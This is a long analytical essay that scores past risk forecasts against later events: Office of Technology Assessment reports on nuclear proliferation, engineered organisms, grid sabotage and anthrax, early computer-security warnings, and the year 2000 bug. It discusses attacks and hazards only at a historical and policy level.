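The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, studied hazards of almost every kind. Its staff wrote for politicians of both parties, so they usually described what could happen and what Congress could do about it, and seldom predicted what would happen. As a result, few of their warnings can be judged right or wrong.

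### How the Office worked

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Congress already had the General Accounting Office, which mainly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service, which answered questions quickly. The Office did longer and more technical studies. According to its annual report to Congress, it completed 14 projects in 1977, on subjects that included saccharin, solar power and the computerisation of tax records. Congress stopped funding the Office in 1995. Its archive runs to more than 100,000 pages.

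Congressional committees requested the office's studies. Its staff then hired contractors, held workshops and recruited an advisory panel from industry, universities and campaign groups. The panel criticised drafts but did not have to endorse the result. For a 1988 report on engineered organisms, the staff visited seven companies and received written comments from 140 people.

The Office's governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which probably discouraged the Office from taking sides. In a 1977 report on nuclear weapons, the staff wrote that they aimed "not to recommend a particular perspective or policy". They set out separate policies for readers who cared most about energy, those who cared most about stopping the spread of weapons, and those who cared about both equally. A 1990 report on electricity described how Congress could act "depending on how seriously the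 problem is viewed". This was a sensible way to serve a divided legislature, but it left readers to judge how likely the harm was.

The verdicts below are based on comparing 12 claims from four of the Office's reports with later events. They are this report's own judgements, not the results of a published audit, and another reader might choose different claims to check.

### Nuclear weapons, 1977

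The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) came out when six countries had tested nuclear explosives. Citing press reports, it said that Israel and South Africa either had nuclear weapons or were about to get them. It also said that several other countries were close, and that a few might choose to get them "over the next few years".

Over the following decade, only Pakistan clearly fitted that last description. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and North Korea first tested one in 2006. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Pakistan alone is fewer than "a few", but the forecast's "may" allows for any number, including none. Governments also worked to keep the number down. In 1988, the United States pressed Taiwan into shutting down its weapons research.

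The staff made a clearer forecast about Argentina. They judged that its reasons against building a nuclear bomb slightly outweighed its reasons for building one "for the foreseeable future". Argentina never built one, and in 1995 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The report's main mistake was about how a poorer country would make a bomb. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The staff wrote that the only dedicated weapons plant a country without advanced technology could build for itself was a small reactor with a facility to extract the plutonium. They thought such a country might buy a commercial centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, but could not develop one. They therefore judged that Pakistan's prospects depended largely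 on a plutonium extraction plant it had ordered from France, and estimated that if Pakistan relied on this plant, it could not have a bomb before the early 1980s.

France withdrew from the deal in 1978, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead, a project it had started before the Office's report appeared. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, had taken designs home in 1975, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. South Africa also made its bombs from enriched uranium. It used a process related to the nozzle process, which the staff had said did not appear to be "a good choice" for a small weapons plant. The Office had recognised that exported centrifuges were dangerous but missed the possibility that a country could copy the design and buy the parts one by one.

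### Field tests of engineered organisms, 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) covered the outdoor release of genetically engineered plants, animals and microbes. Early candidates included "ice-minus" bacteria, which lack a protein that helps frost form on crops. By 1988, researchers had carried out more than a dozen small field tests.

The staff found "no cause for alarm". They wrote that, with adequate review, probably none of the small tests likely within the next several years would cause an environmental problem that was "widespread or difficult to control". They limited the study to roughly the next five years and mostly to small trials. This forecast is the easiest of the 12 to score because the staff specified the harm, a rough likelihood, a deadline and a condition.

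The forecast was about right. By the end of 1993, American researchers had run hundreds of trials, and none is known to have caused damage of that kind. Federal agencies reviewed the trials beforehand, so the forecast's condition also held. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that the Office had suggested ranking tests by probable risk so that regulators would not be "swamped". The Department of Agriculture made a similar change in 1993, when it began letting researchers test six familiar crops by notifying it instead of applying for a permit.

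More serious problems came later. In the early 2000s, a herbicide-tolerant grass escaped from test fields in Oregon and Idaho and has proved hard to eradicate. In 2006, an unapproved experimental rice was found in the American food supply, and its owner, Bayer, later agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle farmers' claims. Weeds resistant to the herbicide glyphosate spread on farms that grew engineered crops commercially from 1996. These events don't contradict the forecast, because they happened after the five years or on commercial farms. But the phrase "no cause for alarm" would have misled anyone who applied it to engineered crops in general.

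In the same report, the staff wrote that herbicide-tolerant crops "could increase or decrease pollution hazards", depending on the herbicide, a claim that no outcome could contradict.

### Attacks on electricity substations, 1990

Substations connect power lines and change their voltage. Many of the largest are unstaffed and remote, and a saboteur with a high-powered rifle can disable some of their equipment. Utilities normally plan for the failure of one major component, or occasionally two. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Physical Vulnerability of Electric Systems to Natural Disasters and Sabotage* (1990) warned that a major city or even several states could lose almost all power after simultaneous attacks on "three to eight sites". Some service might return within hours, but full repairs could take many months.

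The staff declined to estimate how likely such an attack was. They noted that terrorism had not been a major problem in the United States during the 1980s, "but that could change rapidly".

Four later cases come closest to the scenario:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Metcalf transmission substation, California | Gunfire disabled 17 transformers, but operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout |
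| December 2022 | Two substations in Moore County, North Carolina | About 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days |
| December 2022 | Four substations near Tacoma, Washington | At least 14,000 customers lost power |
| February 2023 | Five substations around Baltimore, Maryland | The FBI arrested two people before they could attack |

The Metcalf attack confirmed that rifle fire can disable large transformers and was consistent with the Office's view that the grid can usually survive the loss of one site. The Tacoma attackers hit four sites, within the range of three to eight, but these were local substations, not key points in the transmission network. The Baltimore plot was closer to the scenario, but nobody carried it out.

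The attacks in the table are the best known of many. *Physical Attack on the Power Grid*, a web page that collects such cases, lists 322 reported incidents at American utilities from 2011 to 2014. That figure includes vandalism and unconfirmed reports, so it does not show whether serious sabotage has become more common since 1990. An attack that blacked out several states would certainly be known. Shea (2004) pointed out in *Electric Utility Infrastructure Vulnerabilities* that American power is so reliable that any major outage makes the news.

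The warning prompted some precautions. According to a summary from the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs, much of the Department of Energy's work on power emergencies resulted from the Office of Technology Assessment's report. That work included three simulated emergencies for officials and utilities. Such exercises can speed up repairs, but they probably don't explain why nobody has attacked several key substations at once.

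The Office's staff wrote that no plausible natural disaster should cause widespread outages "for more than a few days if utilities have taken adequate precautions". In January 1998 an ice storm brought down about 1,000 transmission towers in Quebec, and some customers there had no electricity for a month. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power.

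The reassurance counts as a missed alarm, even though Quebec is outside the United States and Puerto Rico's utility had neglected its grid. If we take every long blackout as proof that the precautions were inadequate, no event can contradict the forecast. Quebec's utility had taken precautions, building its lines to withstand ice, though not nearly as much as fell in 1998.

### Anthrax over a city, 1993

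The Office's most quoted number comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). The staff imagined an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over a city, and compared this with 1,000 kilograms of sarin, a nerve agent:

| Weather | Deaths from anthrax | Deaths from sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, sunny day with a light breeze | 130,000–460,000 | 300–700 |
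| Overcast day or night with a moderate wind | 420,000–1.4 million | 400–800 |
| Clear, calm night | 1–3 million | 3,000–8,000 |

The staff used a model of how the wind would carry the cloud to estimate the area in which at least half of unprotected people would receive a fatal dose. To estimate deaths, they multiplied this area by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre, assuming that the survivors inside the area would roughly equal the deaths outside it. On an overcast day the lethal area for anthrax was 140 square kilometres, which gives 420,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

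They also assumed "highly efficient" spraying and unprotected people, and they called some of their assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". They were comparing types of weapon, not predicting an attack, but many retellings leave this out. *Anthrax Biological Weapons*, a chapter on Encyclopedia.com, says that such an attack on Washington "would cause between 1 million and 3 million deaths". That range is for the worst of the three weather cases, and the lowest estimate across all three is about an eighth of the 1 million figure.

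Nobody has sprayed 100 kilograms of anthrax over a city, so events have not tested this conditional forecast. The absence of such an attack and of mass deaths since 1993 is not evidence that the forecast was right or that it was a false alarm.

Smaller attacks can test some of the assumptions. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, punctured plastic bags of impure sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The method and amount were too different from those in the Office's sarin scenario for the death toll to be used to check its figures. But the attack showed that a private group would use such a weapon against civilians. In 1977, the Office had reported that some experts thought politically minded terrorists would avoid mass murder, but its staff added that "nihilist groups may emerge" with different aims, a description that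 fits Aum Shinrikyo well.

The cult had already tried to spread anthrax in the summer of 1993, shortly before the Office published its estimate, by spraying a liquid containing the bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, largely because the cult had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. The estimate assumed deadly spores and an efficient sprayer, so this failure does not contradict it. But the cult was rich and had trained scientists, so its failure suggests that such an attack is harder than the Office's director implied when he wrote in the report's foreword that mass killing "does not require state-of-the-art technology".

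In the autumn of 2001, someone in the United States posted letters containing anthrax spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. That toll from a few grams of spores fits the Office's estimate, which works out at roughly 1 to 30 deaths per gram, but mostly by coincidence. The Office had assumed that an aircraft would spread the spores and that nobody had protection. In 2001, envelopes and mail-sorting machines spread them, and health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people. The letters did confirm that a small amount of well-prepared powder can kill people who handle the post or work nearby.

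A 1979 accident is a better test of how far spores can travel. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, some of them several kilometres downwind. Estimates of the amount released range from less than a gram to several kilograms, so the accident cannot confirm the number of deaths per kilogram. But it showed that spores in the open air can kill at about the distances the Office's model assumed.

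In the 1993 report, the staff also predicted that "for at least the next decade" few if any of the states most actively seeking weapons of mass destruction would be able to deliver them reliably beyond about 1,000 kilometres. By 2003 India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea had all tested missiles with longer ranges. The forecast was probably too low, although a test does not prove that a missile is reliable and "few if any" allows for some exceptions.

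A warning about the former Soviet Union is harder to judge, because it gave no probability and diplomacy may have prevented the harm. The staff said that Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus might break their promises to return the nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia. All three had returned them by the end of 1996, after negotiations and with American money.

### How many claims could be scored

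| Report | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A few more countries may get nuclear weapons within a few years | Cannot be scored ("may") |
| 1977 | Less advanced countries cannot develop uranium enrichment for weapons | Undershot |
| 1977 | No Pakistani bomb before the early 1980s if it depends on the French plant | Cannot be scored (condition not met) |
| 1977 | Argentina is slightly more likely to refrain than to build a bomb | About right |
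| 1988 | Small field tests are unlikely to cause widespread damage | About right |
| 1988 | Herbicide-tolerant crops could increase or decrease pollution | Cannot be scored (fits any outcome) |
| 1990 | Attacks on three to eight key sites could black out a region | Cannot be scored (condition not met) |
| 1990 | The threat of terrorism against the grid could change rapidly | Cannot be scored ("could") |
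| 1990 | No natural disaster should cause widespread outages for more than a few days | Undershot |
| 1993 | An efficient anthrax attack on a city would kill 130,000 to 3 million people | Cannot be scored (condition not met) |
| 1993 | Few if any of the states seeking such weapons will have reliable long-range delivery by 2003 | Undershot |
| 1993 | Former Soviet republics might keep their nuclear weapons | Cannot be scored (treated, no probability) |

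Only five of the 12 claims can be scored. Two were about right, three understated the danger, and none was a false alarm. All five were reassurances, statements that something was unlikely or out of reach, and a mistaken reassurance can only be a missed alarm. The staff hedged nearly all their warnings with "may", "could" or "if", so those warnings could hardly become false alarms. The results therefore don't show that the Office was too complacent, and five claims are too few to show much about how often it was wrong in general.

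Official risk reports often quantify an event's harm but not its probability, and readers can easily mistake the harm estimate for a forecast. An attack that would kill a million people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 1,000, but one death a year if the probability is one in a million. The Office's anthrax estimate is compatible with either probability. A summary can make the problem worse by omitting details. For example, the abstract of *Physical Vulnerabilities of Electric Systems to Sabotage* (Roy, 1990) states that a small group of attackers could cause "widespread, long-lasting power outages", but doesn't mention that some power might return within hours.

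Reassurances need equally careful reading, because they often depend on somebody taking precautions. The Office's forecast about field tests assumed adequate review, which regulators provided. Its forecast about blackouts assumed adequate precautions by utilities, but the same report noted that utilities generally considered the risk too low to justify spending much on it. A reader in 1990 therefore had good reason to doubt the reassurance about blackouts, long before Hurricane Maria.

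## Early warnings about computer and internet security

The Office of Technology Assessment warned Congress about network security in 1994, but experts had been giving similar warnings since 1970. Most of them correctly said that computers were easy to break into. Others said that a surprise attack could cripple the country or that the internet would collapse under its own traffic, and neither has happened.

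### Computers that could not keep intruders out

In the 1960s the US military and its contractors began buying computers that many people could use at once from distant terminals. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, led a task force on whether such machines could safely hold secrets. Its report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and a guarded terminal, but not an open system with uncleared users and unprotected lines. The weak points included wiretaps, stray radio emissions and "trap-doors", hidden ways past the controls that a programmer might leave deliberately or by mistake. The conclusions did not estimate when any harm would occur or how large it would be.

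Two years later, a panel working for the US Air Force put a price on the problem. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that "tiger teams", experts who attack a computer to test it, had succeeded in every known attempt. The panel estimated how much a hostile user would have to spend to break into one type of system:

| State of the system | Cost of the improvement | Cost of breaking in |
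|---|---|---|
| As delivered | None | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | Break-in blocked |

These judgements were rough, but some evidence supported the second row. After one successful break-in, engineers spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large system. A second team then broke in with less than a week's work. The panel called patching known faults "futile" as a way to keep secrets from uncleared users of the same machine. It also noticed that customers installed manufacturers' updates without question, so an enemy could hide a trap door in one. The panel knew of no case where this had happened.

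Later events support the panel on both points. Software makers still rely on patches, and the main public catalogue of software flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024, partly because more people were looking for them. In 2020 Russian spies hid a trap door in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The panel's claim that a complete redesign would keep intruders out has not been tested in a comparable way, because most computer makers kept building on their existing systems.

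In *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council committee extended the warning from military secrets to the whole economy. It wrote that a modern thief could steal "more with a computer than with a gun", and that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. The committee blamed the market, because few customers demanded security and vendors therefore had little reason to supply it. One careless user could also endanger everyone on the same network, much as a factory pollutes its neighbours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990), the committee's chairman, David Clark, called recent break-ins "leading indicators" of wider problems in the next decade.

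The best-known of those incidents was the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in November 1988. Its creator, a graduate student named Robert Morris, apparently intended no damage, but a design mistake made the worm infect the same machines repeatedly until they stalled. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers began as a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the 60,000 or so machines then online. The General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

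Clark's forecast was about right. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU e-mail worm infected millions of computers in days. The remark about thieves has also held up. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the online exchange Bybit, more than was taken in any known armed robbery.

### The "electronic Pearl Harbor"

In the 1990s officials began to compare a future computer attack with the 1941 Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor. John Deutch, who directed the CIA, is often quoted as an early source of this comparison. In *Foreign Information Warfare Programs and Capabilities* (Deutch, 1996), he told the Senate that his greatest concern was a coordinated attack by hackers, terrorists or a hostile state. He expected the organised threat to grow "over the next decade". He added that attackers would need the intent to attack, detailed knowledge of the target, access to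 it and a way to judge the effect.

Air Force Magazine (1996) quotes Deutch telling the senators, "I don't know whether we will face an electronic Pearl Harbor", though he was prepared to predict "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents". The next day a newspaper reported his warning that hackers "could launch" such attacks but omitted his doubts. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* cites that article as the earliest known public use of the phrase.

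In *Critical Foundations* (1997), the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection saw "no electronic disaster around the corner" and thought that bombs and other physical attacks were probably still the greater worry. But it found that the ability to do harm through networks was growing at an alarming rate. It feared that a false command to a power station's control computer could do as much damage as a backpack full of explosives, and it also named oil and gas pipelines as targets.

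The evidence for these warnings included a military exercise in 1997, in which a team using hacking tools from the internet spent three months probing several hundred unclassified Defense Department networks and got into many of them. The exercise proved that the military's networks were weak, but its attacks on power companies were scripted, so it did not prove that hackers could black out a city. The commission also estimated that 17 million people had the skills for a cyber attack in 1996. Very few of them can have attempted a serious one, so the number of capable people is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

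Officials repeatedly compared a future cyberattack to Pearl Harbor. In June 1998 the director of the National Security Agency spoke of "a window of opportunity for an electronic Pearl Harbor", but he conceded that random hackers were the more immediate problem, according to Government Executive's *Experts warn of danger of cyber attacks* (1998). *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (Trautman, 2016) quotes Leon Panetta's warning that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be" an attack on the power grid. As defence secretary in 2012, Panetta warned of "physical destruction and the loss of life", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reports. None of these statements gave a date by which an attack would happen.

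No known cyber attack has killed close to 2,402 people. The costliest so far is probably NotPetya, destructive code that Russian military hackers released on 27 June 2017. They hid it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program, the method that Anderson's panel had described 45 years earlier. The code spread by itself through company networks and within hours had disabled computers at the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms outside Ukraine. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Five of the worst-hit companies put their losses at about $2 billion in total, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate rather than a sum of losses companies reported.

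The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 came closer to the commission's warning about energy supplies. Criminals broke into the company's business computers. Its pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and when the company shut it for five days as a precaution, many filling stations ran dry. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, and the US government later recovered about half of it. The commission had worried about saboteurs taking over a pipeline's controls, but these attackers wanted money and are not known to have reached the controls.

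### The L0pht's thirty minutes

Seven members of the L0pht, a group of Boston-area hackers who published flaws in commercial software, testified to a Senate committee under their hacker names on 19 May 1998. The committee's chairman asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the entire nation within 30 minutes. A member called Mudge replied that they could, and that it would take only "one of us with just a few packets" (U.S. Senate, *S. Hrg. 105-609*).

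The claim depended on how large networks exchange traffic. Carriers such as AT&T and MCI use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and at the time they mostly accepted these messages without checking them. Mudge said that an attacker could cut the big carriers off from one another for as long as he liked, and that engineers would need a few days to work out what was happening.

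Accounts differ on whether the flaw had been fixed before the hearing. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) stated that the authorities knew about it but had done nothing. In Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), an oral history of the group, a member called Space Rogue recalls that equipment makers had patched it by then. Both accounts could be true if network operators had not yet installed the patch.

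Nobody carried out the attack, so the claim cannot be judged right or wrong. Accidents suggest that the mechanism was real but that engineers could usually repair the damage faster than Mudge expected. In April 1997 a small American internet provider mistakenly announced itself as the best route to much of the internet and disrupted traffic for hours. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country but also cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours. These accidents do not show how well engineers would cope with an attacker who kept repeating the disruption.

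The chairman also asked how much damage a foreign government could do if it hired such a group. The National Security Archive's *When Hackers Went to the Hill* (2019) calls this question prescient, because foreign hackers have since become a significant problem.

### Metcalfe's forecast of collapse

In December 1995, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for local computer networks, predicted in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's archive of such predictions. One of his 11 reasons, according to the archive, was that the internet's basic design coped badly with overload. He also argued that flat-rate fees could not pay for the new capacity that growth would require.

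Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, later explained that his forecast required a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL in August, users lost 118 million hours, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least eight. Metcalfe ate the printed column in front of about 1,000 people at a conference, though he maintained that "we were lucky".

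Bradner (1997) gave a better explanation in *Was Bob a year too early?*, which is that the internet is a collection of separate networks, so serious trouble in one or more of them does not bring down the rest. Providers did add capacity, but they had paying customers to serve regardless of Metcalfe's warning, and he still complained in 1997 that they cooperated too little. It is therefore hard to argue that the warning prevented what it predicted, so it counts as a false alarm.

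### Reported and modelled losses

In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Many victims never complain, so the true losses are higher. But much of the total has little to do with insecure software. Investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to hand over their savings, accounted for about $6.6 billion.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a modelled estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To produce it, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and used global spending on security as a third indicator. The estimate is 30 times the FBI's figure, partly because it covers the whole world and counts the cost of defence as well as damage.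 It leaves out stolen trade secrets and harm to reputations. Even at $100 billion a year, routine crime and the defences against it would cost ten times as much as NotPetya, the worst single attack.

### Were the experts wrong about the disaster?

A common view is that experts were right about weakness and crime but wrong about the form and date of the disaster. The individual forecasts support only part of this:

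| Warning | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1970: open systems cannot be made secure with existing technology | None | About right |
| 1972: repaired systems remain cheap to break into | None | About right |
| 1990: breaches will become more widespread | Next decade | About right |
| 1991: terrorists may do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb | None | Cannot be scored ("may") |
| 1995: the internet will collapse from overload | 1996 | Overshot |
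| 1996: very large incidents will occur | None | About right, but vague |
| 1997: no electronic disaster is around the corner | Near future | About right |
| 1998: there is an opportunity for an "electronic Pearl Harbor" | None | Cannot be scored (no probability or date) |
| 1998: seven hackers could disable the internet in 30 minutes | None | Cannot be scored (nobody tried) |

The experts were right that systems had flaws, but this was easier to forecast, since a single flaw is enough to prove it. Anderson's prices and Clark's ten-year forecast were riskier and deserve more credit.

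Metcalfe predicted a disaster by a certain date, and it did not happen. The officials who compared the threat to Pearl Harbor gave no date, so it is mostly unfair to fault these warnings for getting the date wrong. The comparison was misleading because it suggested one deadly surprise attack by an enemy state, whereas most of the actual harm has come from theft, extortion and espionage over many years. Governments and companies also spent heavily on security after these warnings, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that the warnings were false alarms.

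### Delayed catastrophe or no war at all

People who think a catastrophic attack has only been delayed can point to signs of preparation. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, in some cases at least five years earlier, so that they could disrupt services in a future conflict. Deutch's distinction between capability and intent would explain why they have held back. A government may save such an attack for a war, because using it in peacetime would invite retaliation and reveal the method.

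The absence of a catastrophic attack since 1996 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it makes frequent catastrophes implausible but can't rule out rare ones. If the chance of such an attack were 10% a year, the probability of 30 years without one would be about 4%. At 2% a year, it would be about 55%.

Sceptics questioned warnings of an electronic Pearl Harbor early on. In 1998, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, described the menacing scenarios as "only scenarios". Jim Lewis, a former Clinton administration technology official, later noted that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since 1995 but no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism, according to OODA Loop. Terrorists seem to have found bombs and guns easier to use.

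Thomas Rid, a political scientist, made a more fundamental objection in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2011 article that became a book. Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, force an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose. No cyber attack on record met all three conditions. Rid classed political cyber attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and thought they often replaced violence. For example, the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges without killing anyone.

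Events in Ukraine mostly support Rid. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers there for up to six hours. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian missiles and drones did far more damage to the Ukrainian grid than hackers had. But cyberattacks can kill indirectly. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had led to the deaths of 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients over about five years. Rid's argument is also about what counts as war, so a reader can accept it and still expect an attack that costs far more than NotPetya.

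### AI and the discovery of software flaws

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic limited access to the model so that selected companies could repair their software first.

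These discoveries confirm Anderson's view that repaired systems still contain flaws, but they may weaken the argument that patching is futile. In 1972 nobody had a systematic way to find the remaining flaws. If AI can find nearly all of them cheaply, defenders could remove them before attackers use them. Patches would help only where operators install them, however, and the control computers in power stations and waterworks, which worried the 1997 commission, are often old and hard to update.

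AI can also help attackers carry out long operations. Anterola and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. When every step has to succeed, small gains in reliability matter a great deal. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one with a 99% chance completes it about 72% of the time. They report that models have made progress on the test, but note that it does not directly measure success against real targets.

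In their main calculation, they assume that AI increases the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds, but not the harm from each success. On that assumption, AI would bring more of the theft and extortion that already cause most of the losses. Someone who expects a catastrophe has to argue that AI will also make the worst attacks more destructive, or that it will give people who want mass destruction the skills they have so far lacked.

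## The year 2000 computer bug

The year 2000 bug was a software flaw that could do harm without an attacker, and programmers knew decades in advance when it could cause failures. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. The outcome alone cannot settle this, as with other forecasts that people acted on, but some countries and many small firms did little to prepare, so they can serve as a rough control group.

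### Two-digit years and embedded chips

Early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, such as 98 for 1998, because computer memory was expensive. They expected somebody to replace their programs before the century ended.

Suppose a customer makes a 180-day deposit on 1 October 1999. The deposit matures on 29 March 2000, which the bank's computer stores as 29/03/00. To work out the interest, the program subtracts 99 from 00 and treats the deposit as having matured more than 99 years before the customer made it. The program may then reject the deposit or calculate a large negative sum.

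In 1986 the computer security manager at a bank warned that its new accounting software would start failing months before the year 2000, first on 180-day deposits, then on 90-day deposits and finally on ordinary accounts. Senior managers refused to reconsider, and the bank later had to spend a fortune on repairs. Ross Anderson, who worked for the manager at the time and later taught computer security at Cambridge University, tells the story in *The Millennium Bug* (1999).

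Programmers could widen the year to four digits or use "windowing", which tells the program to read, for example, 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. Both changes were simple, but a large company had to find every date in millions of lines of code and test whether its repaired programs still worked together.

A separate fear concerned embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts, medical devices and power station controls. There were billions of them, and at first nobody knew which ones kept track of the date. Engineers would have to replace any faulty hardware. The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that this fear was never very plausible, because changing a battery can reset a chip's clock, so a machine that depended on the correct date would already have been failing regularly.

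### Forecasts from 1996 to 1999

In 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of business software and expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998. Instead, automatic tools cut the cost to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of very roughly 100.

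Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank's securities business in New York, made the best-known forecast of a recession. In July 1997 he estimated a 30% chance of a worldwide slump as severe as that of 1973–74, and in November he raised the estimate to 40%. In March 1998 he raised it to 60% in *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998) and wrote that US output could fall by at least 4%. By July his estimate was 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998).

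Yardeni conceded that there was "nothing scientific" about these odds. He based them mostly on progress reports from US federal agencies, because he had no similar reports from companies, and he assumed that the agencies' slow pace was fairly typical.

Other economists were much calmer. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, told a conference before the date change that the consensus was for a loss of 0.2% or 0.3% of US output and no recession, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* recounts that the Australian Treasury also expected little damage, because firms knew exactly when the problem would arrive and could make other arrangements.

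In July 1998 Ross Anderson gave Cambridge University a fuller set of odds:

- 5% for serious disruption across Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours
- 15% for lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities
- 60% for indirect harm from business failures abroad
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

Politicians and auditors mostly avoided numbers, and no outcome could clearly contradict the statements quoted here. Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the bug, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major world recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). In early 1999 his committee dismissed talk of the death of civilisation but called the problem "very real" and wanted more work "to avert serious disruptions", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed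 to avert disruptions* (1999). The General Accounting Office (GAO) labelled the bug a "high-risk" area, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Bungled Y2K Planning, According to Newly Declassified Docs* (2015). In testimony, GAO (1998) spoke of the "unprecedented challenges" of a "crisis".

In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters usually projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail.

Official forecasts for the United States became more confident as repairs progressed. In October 1998 John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, already expected "nuisances, not crises" (Garamone, 1998, *Y2K Problem Will Be Nuisance, Not Crisis*). In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that American power, telephone, financial and transport networks would "make a successful transition" (International Information Programs, 1999, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*).

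Forecasts for other countries stayed gloomy. In October 1999 a US intelligence official told Congress that the bug could cause or worsen humanitarian crises. A reporter asking a question in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) said the intelligence agencies considered Russia, Ukraine, China, Egypt, India and Indonesia "especially vulnerable". According to a press article reposted by the Cult Education Institute (2000), studies had also raised doubts about Japan, Italy and Venezuela, and Paraguay's own coordinator expected enough disruption to require martial law. In November the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

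### What failed

In the most serious known failure, a ground station for American spy satellites could not process their data for several hours. Hamre said that some data were lost for good but that a backup system met the most important military needs. Engineers had tested the station's computers only in separate parts, because the station ran continuously and had no duplicate. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a faulty repair caused the failure. The Pentagon's roughly 2,100 other critical systems worked normally.

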